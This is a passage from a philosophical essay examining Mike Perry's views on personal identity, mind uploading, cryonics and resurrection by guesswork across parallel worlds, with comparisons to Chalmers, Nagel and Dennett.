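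Other critics rely on Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which implies that any consistent formal system rich enough for ordinary mathematics cannot prove some true statement. People can see that the statement is true, so these critics conclude that minds can do something no computer can. Perry, following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, replies that people recognize such truths with useful but fallible rules of thumb, which computers can use too.

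### Programs that pass for people

In 2000 no program could converse like a normal adult, but Perry imagined one that could. In a long test, it and a human questioner would get to know each other, and the program would mention having a cold and ask whether the questioner's car was fixed. Perry was inclined to think that such a program would have some sentience, because it would have to show goals, learning and adaptability. He was less sure of this than about an emulated brain, since people can imitate feelings they do not have.

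Language models now converse fluently on almost any subject, and judges in short text-based tests often take them for people. Such tests are easier to pass than the long acquaintance Perry had in mind. The models also weaken his argument from conversation, because developers train them on vast amounts of human writing in which people often mention their colds and their cars. A program can learn to make such remarks without having had the experiences they describe. Perry considered copying the workings of a person's brain better evidence of feeling than conversation alone, but these models don't do that.

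Perry lived long enough to see these models. His 2024 editorial in Alcor's *Cryonics* lists war, terrorism, climate change and falling birth rates as possible threats to humanity, but does not mention AI. His 2020 article *Some Thoughts on "Coming Back"* includes a story set in a virtual town full of "avatars", who chat and serve in shops, but a character explains that they are not real people. Perry compares them to figures in a dream. Later he says they would presumably have few rights or none, though he thinks the question would need care. By 2020, at least, he did not assume that everything that could hold a normal conversation was a person.

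### A book of brain states

Perry himself raises the most difficult case for his theory. He imagines an enormous book in which each page records the complete state of someone's brain a tiny interval after the state on the previous page. Page numbers stand for times, so everything that happened in the brain has a counterpart in the book. If the right structure were enough for consciousness, the book would seem to be conscious even while it sat on a shelf.

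Perry denies that it is conscious. He says the same of characters in a film, even one detailed enough to show every particle in their bodies. He argues that a conscious system must be able to interact with someone outside it, and that time in the system must correspond to time as we experience it, not merely to the order of pages.

Perry admits that this distinction is not perfectly clear. The molecules in a page are always moving slightly. And if every possible history happens somewhere, as he believes, then every book that records a possible life matches an active process somewhere. He says this may or may not change how we should regard the book.

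His requirement gives a sensible result for the book, which would have the same words on page 40 whatever anyone asked it. It is harder to reconcile with his view that only the sequence of states matters. Suppose an emulated woman spends an afternoon alone in a virtual garden. Engineers know in advance exactly what she will do, and they disconnect every circuit the computer will not need. The computer still goes through the same states, but if someone called to the woman, she could no longer answer. Either she is still conscious, and the ability to interact is not necessary, or her consciousness depended on circuits that were doing nothing.

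It might be better to exclude the book by requiring each state to cause the next. The states of a brain or a working computer do this, but page 40 does not cause page 41. The woman in the garden would still be conscious under this rule. Perry would have to apply it carefully, because he holds that a person can survive in a duplicate that arose by accident. He could require causal links during a period of conscious activity but not between a death and a later revival. Causation would then matter to whether anyone is having an experience, but not to who that person is.

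### Chalmers's two questions

Chalmers asks separately whether an upload would be conscious and, if so, whether it would be the person whose brain was scanned. Perry tends to answer these questions together.

Chalmers addresses the question about consciousness by imagining a gradual replacement of the brain, much like Perry's. If consciousness vanished suddenly, replacing a single tiny part would have ended it. If it faded, the person might at some stage see only in black and white while sincerely insisting that colours looked the same as ever. Chalmers finds both outcomes implausible and concludes that consciousness would probably last throughout the replacement.

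This argument is stronger than one based on conversation, because the new parts preserve the brain's organisation as well as its behaviour. It is not a proof, and Chalmers accepts that the process could conceivably turn people into beings who behave normally but feel nothing. He also thinks consciousness involves something beyond the physical facts, so someone can reject Perry's materialism and still agree with him that uploads would be conscious.

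Chalmers does not think this settles the question of identity. He imagines a molecule-for-molecule twin with the same conscious states as him. If someone killed Chalmers and spared the twin, he says, Chalmers would be dead, so two people can have the same organisation without being the same person. Perry would reject the example as described, since he counts two bodies with the same experience as one person. Their disagreement is about Interchangeability, and evidence that computers can be conscious would not resolve it.

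Chalmers leans towards thinking that people would survive an upload that destroyed the brain, but he is unsure and would hesitate before undergoing one. He is more confident that they would survive gradual uploading. He also cites a 2009 survey that asked 931 professional philosophers about a teleporter that rebuilds the traveller from new matter. Of those who answered, 38 per cent accepted or leaned towards the view that the traveller survives, and 31 per cent accepted or leaned towards the view that the traveller dies.

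### Uploading for people who want their bodies back

Many cryonicists hope to wake in a healthy biological body and regard an upload as only a copy. In his 2020 article, Perry suggests that uploading could still help them. He argues that reviving a frozen patient will be so difficult that any clinic able to do it will probably also be able, or nearly able, to emulate a brain. The clinic could extract the information from the patient's brain and make repairs electronically before attempting any kind of revival.

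Perry also proposes running the patient as a temporary upload, who could get used to the future and then decide whether to return to a biological body. Anyone who chose to return could have the memories from this period added to their biological brain before the clinic woke it. Perry expects most people who object to uploading to change their minds eventually, partly because emulations should need less energy and protection than bodies.

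Electronic repair should be acceptable even to someone who thinks an upload would be a different person, since a clinic can correct a record without running it. Such a sceptic might still object to a temporary upload. Chalmers considers a similar case in which a clinic makes one or more uploads from a preserved brain and later reactivates the brain. He says a sceptic about uploading might count only the reactivated patient as the original. For that sceptic, Perry's plan would create a second person, stop running them and put their memories into the patient's head. Perry recognises that some people would refuse a temporary upload on such grounds, but he sets their worry aside in his article.

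No clinic could attempt any of this yet. Hi-News.ru's *Цифровая копия человеческого мозга* (2026) reports that scientists still cannot observe a living human brain, with its 86 billion neurons, in enough detail to copy it. Stanford researchers plan to spend five years collecting data to build a "digital twin" of the human brain, but The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) notes doubts that this is feasible or useful.

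Work on insects has gone further. According to Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026), the company Eon Systems demonstrated an emulation of a fruit fly's brain in March 2026. The emulation has 139,255 neurons and about fifty million synapses, and it controls a simulated body that walks and grooms itself. It has no rules for changing its own connections, so it cannot form memories. A person emulated in the same way might wake with their old memories but could not form new ones, and so would have no further continuers.

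## Choosing a theory of identity that no experiment can test

Suppose engineers solve all these problems and a patient wakes as a flawless emulation. She recognises her children, remembers her childhood and believes she is the woman who died. Someone who thinks people survive as copies would expect this, and so would someone who thinks the woman is dead and the emulation only closely resembles her. Perry describes this as a case of contrastive underdetermination, in which rival theories fit all possible observations equally well.

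Perry thinks the copy problem is permanently underdetermined. Other cases are temporary. Before telescopes, people could think of the stars either as distant suns or as small lights nearby, and better observations eventually showed which view was right. Researchers may learn how to revive a frozen brain, but Perry doubts that they could ever learn whether the person who wakes is the original.

### The day-person

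Perry illustrates the problem with an idea from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, in which each of us is a "day-person" who lasts only until the next loss of consciousness. Each morning a new person wakes in the same body with yesterday's memories and mistakenly believes they went to bed the night before. That belief is no evidence against the theory, because an exact duplicate would have it too.

Hardly anyone takes this theory seriously, and Perry suggests that natural selection is the reason. People who expected to stop existing at bedtime would have lived for the moment and put little effort into raising children. This explains why most of us believe that we survive sleep, but it doesn't show that we are right, since the belief would have been just as useful if false. Perry accepts that both theories fit the facts. In *An Alternative to Quantum Archaeology in Resurrecting the Dead* (2013),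 he says that whether we survive sleep depends only on how we define a person, and that we can choose our theory "to a certain extent".

### Choosing by consequences

In his 2019 article, Perry proposes that when theories fit the facts equally well, we should choose the one with the best consequences. He admits that this raises another philosophical problem in place of the first, since people disagree about which consequences are best. He therefore describes two versions of the method. Under the restrictive version, survival may depend on the original body, so people should preserve as much of it as they can. Under the expansive version, a person survives unless some reasonable test could show otherwise. Perry prefers the expansive version because it offers more people a way back to life.

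In his book, Perry compares the problem of survival to squaring the circle. In 1882 Ferdinand von Lindemann proved that a ruler and compass cannot construct a square with exactly the same area as a given circle. But simple methods come so close that no instrument could detect the error, which is good enough for any practical purpose. Perry wants to redefine survival similarly, so that the problem has a solution and people still get what they wanted.

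Perry rejects some definitions of identity that would make survival easy. He thinks people would give up too much by accepting the Buddhist doctrine of non-self, in the version he discusses, because it treats memories of one's own past as unimportant. His own definition requires such memories, but not the original matter or any guaranteed link between the memories and recorded history.

The comparison with the circle is helpful, but it makes Perry's solution look better than it is. Everyone can agree on how large the error in the square is and that it does not matter, but critics of copying think Perry may be giving up what they wanted, which was to be the one who wakes up.

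### Whether this is wishful thinking

Perry says he rejects stricter definitions, like More's requirement of a causal link, because they would mean that most of the dead could never be brought back. He would then have to accept either that the world contains terrible wrongs that nobody can put right or that permanent death is acceptable, "neither of which I am prepared to do". He seems to believe his theory because he finds the alternative unbearable.

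Perry defends choosing in this way by saying that he does so only when evidence cannot decide. He accepts evolution, for example, because the fossils support it, even though some people would prefer a creator. In the article he hopes that his choice about copies will not seem "just a matter of taste".

The success of this defence depends on whether there is a hidden fact about who wakes up. If there is, a theory's appeal is not evidence that it is true, even if no experiment could ever show that it is false.

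If there is no hidden fact, we only have to decide how to describe the situation and what to care about. Good consequences are then a sensible reason for choosing a definition, as they are when a parliament sets the age of adulthood. But the choice doesn't change what happens in the clinic, where one body has stopped working and another wakes with its memories. Perry seems to take this view when he says that surviving sleep is a matter of definition. Yet he also writes that people want it to be "really us" who come back, which suggests that he hoped for more than a favourable definition.

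### Other comforting beliefs

Taken literally, the expansive version would allow far more than survival by copying. For instance, no test could rule out that the dead are living in an undetectable heaven. Perry excludes this because he is a materialist and rejects anything that reason cannot investigate. He also denies that people survive through their children or their reputation, because neither carries any memory of the earlier life. His method does not license every comforting belief, mainly because these other commitments limit it.

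Another limit is Ockham's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the observations. Perry notes that it can mislead, since a flat Earth would be simpler than a round one if both fitted the observations equally well. It is also hard to apply to his own beliefs. He considers an infinite, unthinking collection of universes simpler than an infinite God, but many people would think a single universe simpler than either.

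The method is least convincing when Perry uses it to support Unboundedness. Whether every possible history happens somewhere is a question about what exists, and redefining our terms cannot settle it. In his book, Perry relies partly on the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which every possible outcome of a quantum event happens in some branch of reality. He rates this interpretation a toss-up, and thinks that if many-worlds were false, Unboundedness would still be a toss-up. If both chances were exactly a half, and many-worlds guaranteed Unboundedness, the probability of Unboundedness would be three in four. Perry says only that it has "a good, fighting chance".

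By 2019 Perry was adopting Unboundedness by the expansive method, although he thought experiments might one day test it. He suggests that the success of quantum computers could support many worlds. But he says that rival theories without the extra worlds make the same predictions, and if so, a working quantum computer would support them just as much.

### The cautious patient

A patient might accept that nobody can settle the question and still insist on keeping the original body. Keeping it would lose the patient little except money if people can survive as copies, whereas trusting a copy would be fatal if they cannot. Perry does not explain in his article why someone with this worry should prefer the expansive view.

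Perry could have said that someone who guarded against every untestable danger would have to refuse anaesthetics, in case the day-person theory is true, so a cautious patient has to ask how plausible each danger is. Perry could also have said that refusing to be copied can be fatal, if people do survive as copies and the original is beyond repair.

Suppose a woman thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that she would survive as a copy. Her clinic can certainly make one, but has only a 50 per cent chance of repairing her brain, so copying gives her the better chance of surviving. If a failed repair would leave the information in her brain intact, she could raise her chance to 90 per cent by asking the clinic to attempt the repair first and copy her only if it fails. So caution is a good reason to prefer the original when a clinic can save it, but it does not justify forbidding copying as a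 last resort.

### The erased coin toss

Most people who have died left no brain to repair or copy. The nineteenth-century Russian philosopher Nikolai Fedorov hoped that science would one day trace their atoms back through history and return each one to its old place. Perry thinks quantum physics makes this very unlikely. He proposes instead that future people gather every surviving record of the dead and fill the gaps with guesswork. He calls this "parallel recreation" and explains it with the example of a coin.

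An experimenter tosses a coin, picks it up without looking and shakes it, which erases the result. He then tosses it again and writes down what he sees. Perry asks in what sense the second toss recreates the lost result, and considers three answers:

- **There is one history, and origin matters.** The first result is gone for good. Even if the coin lands the same way again, the second result is only a copy.
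- **There is one history, but origin does not matter.** The experimenter has an even chance of getting the lost result back. The odds are far worse for a person. Guessing just a hundred independent bits correctly has a chance of about one in 10<sup>30</sup>, and a person contains vastly more information than that.
- **There are many parallel histories, and origin does not matter.** The first toss came up heads in half the worlds and tails in the other half, and so did the second. Both lost results have certainly returned.

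Perry accepts the third answer, even though the second result still differs from the first in half the worlds. He does not count these mismatches as failures, because the experimenter never saw the first result. Under Interchangeability, the experimenter is one person across all these worlds because he has the same experience in each, and he is no more connected to one lost result than to the other.

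The obvious objection is that the first coin landed one way or the other in each world, whether or not anyone looked. Perry replies that "loss of information makes the past ambiguous". This is difficult to accept because his own book describes a principle of physics by which the light leaving any event carries a complete record of it. The first result may therefore still be travelling through space, where nobody can read it. Perry says that information so far out of reach has no single value for the observer. This makes the past ambiguous for the experimenter, but not necessarily ambiguous in itself.

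### Alice and Bob

Perry then applies the same reasoning to a person. Alice dies, and her friend Bob collects everything anyone still knows about her. He fills in the rest at random, favoring more likely details and ruling out anything that contradicts the records. The woman who wakes seems to Bob and everyone else exactly like the Alice they lost. A critic objects that she is a fantasy, or at best a version of Alice from some other world.

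Perry answers with a simplified case with only five possible Alices. Suppose they differ only in a childhood secret that Alice never told anyone. Before her death, each version lives in her own set of worlds, and Bob, who knows nothing of the secret, has the same experience in all of them. After her death, the same records survive in every world. Bob's random guesses about the secret produce different Alices in different worlds, so all five exist again, each with Bob beside her. The full set of Alice-and-Bob pairs is the same as before, so Perry concludes that the resurrection can happen in only one way.

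In a world that lost the second Alice, Bob may well create the fourth Alice instead. The second Alice then wakes in some other world, beside a Bob who cannot tell the difference. Perry does not consider this a mistake, because he thinks Bob was always in more than one of those worlds.

Unboundedness makes the guessed memories true of somebody, as in the case of Anna, the stroke patient, and ensures that guesses made elsewhere will bring back the other Alices. Without it, there may be only one lost Alice and one guess, which would almost certainly be wrong. Perry acknowledges that in a single world most people created by guesswork would be "unhistorical fantasies". Alice would then still be dead, although Bob's new companion would be a real person with a life of her own.

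Unboundedness alone is not enough, however. Someone who believes in parallel worlds but rejects Interchangeability can say that many Bobs each lost a particular friend, and that most of them now have someone else's friend.

Suppose Bob later finds a diary in which Alice recorded a different secret from the one the new Alice remembers. Perry counts future discoveries as part of the historical record, so this Alice never fitted the history of Bob's world, though she would still be a continuer of an Alice elsewhere. Because Bob can never rule out the existence of such a diary, he can never be sure that his Alice is authentic to his own world, even by Perry's standard.

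That standard is also easy to meet. Almost any coherent set of memories can qualify, so the fact that Alice's do is little comfort to Bob. A man with vivid but imaginary memories of life as a Roman soldier might count as the continuer of a real soldier in another world. Perry accepts that this could be a genuine resurrection, though he expects people who understand the brain better to take little notice of such cases.

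Perry took comfort in the idea. In his talk, he showed his parents' wedding photograph from 1946 and said he especially wanted to bring them back. He estimated that an asteroid-sized object nine miles wide could store the information for one version of everyone who has ever lived.

### Why Perry still recommended cryonics

Perry imagines a retiree called Hank, who objects that it seems pointless to pay for preservation if everyone will return anyway. Hank wants to go on drinking wine with his friends, playing golf and making love. He sees no reason why people who rebuilt him by guesswork would do a worse job than people who thawed him, so he chooses an ordinary burial.

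Perry replies that in an endless life Hank would eventually want more than these pleasures and would come to care about his own past. Invented memories would then seem less real to him, even if they were true of a Hank in another world. This reply is consistent with Perry's view of the coin, because origin could matter to how good a life is without deciding whether the person survives. But Perry is only predicting Hank's tastes, and Hank may reasonably doubt the prediction.

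Timing is a more practical consideration, since Perry thinks a general resurrection might have to wait for centuries or millennia, perhaps while researchers find out whether distant civilisations recorded events on Earth through their telescopes. A cryonics patient could return earlier, have more time to do good and help to bring back everyone else. Perry calls resurrection by guesswork a "backstop" and says it is better to be a benefactor than just a beneficiary.

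Perry also suggests that people in the future may look more kindly on those who chose cryonics. This argument is weaker because he admits that many people cannot afford cryonics, and benevolent revivers would hardly hold that against them.

Perry also does not think that a guaranteed return makes death safe. He considers a "suicide lottery", in which a man buys a ticket and arranges for a friend to kill him painlessly in his sleep unless he wins. He hopes to wake only in worlds where he is rich. Perry answers that the losers will have continuers too, because others will resurrect them, so the man will most likely wake no better off than any other suicide. The man would also know little about what he would wake to, and Perry thinks this is itself a reason to choose preservation. Preservation also keeps options open, since relatives can bury a frozen body later but cannot freeze ashes.

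The best reason is that cryonics could work even if Unboundedness is false. Perry points out that reviving a well-preserved patient would require no guesswork and no assumptions about other worlds. Even someone who gives Unboundedness a three-in-four chance should worry about the one-in-four chance that it is false, because a guess would then almost certainly produce a stranger. Perry planned for both possibilities in his book, asking to be frozen when he died and, if the preservation was inadequate, for his revivers to fill in the missing memories by guesswork.
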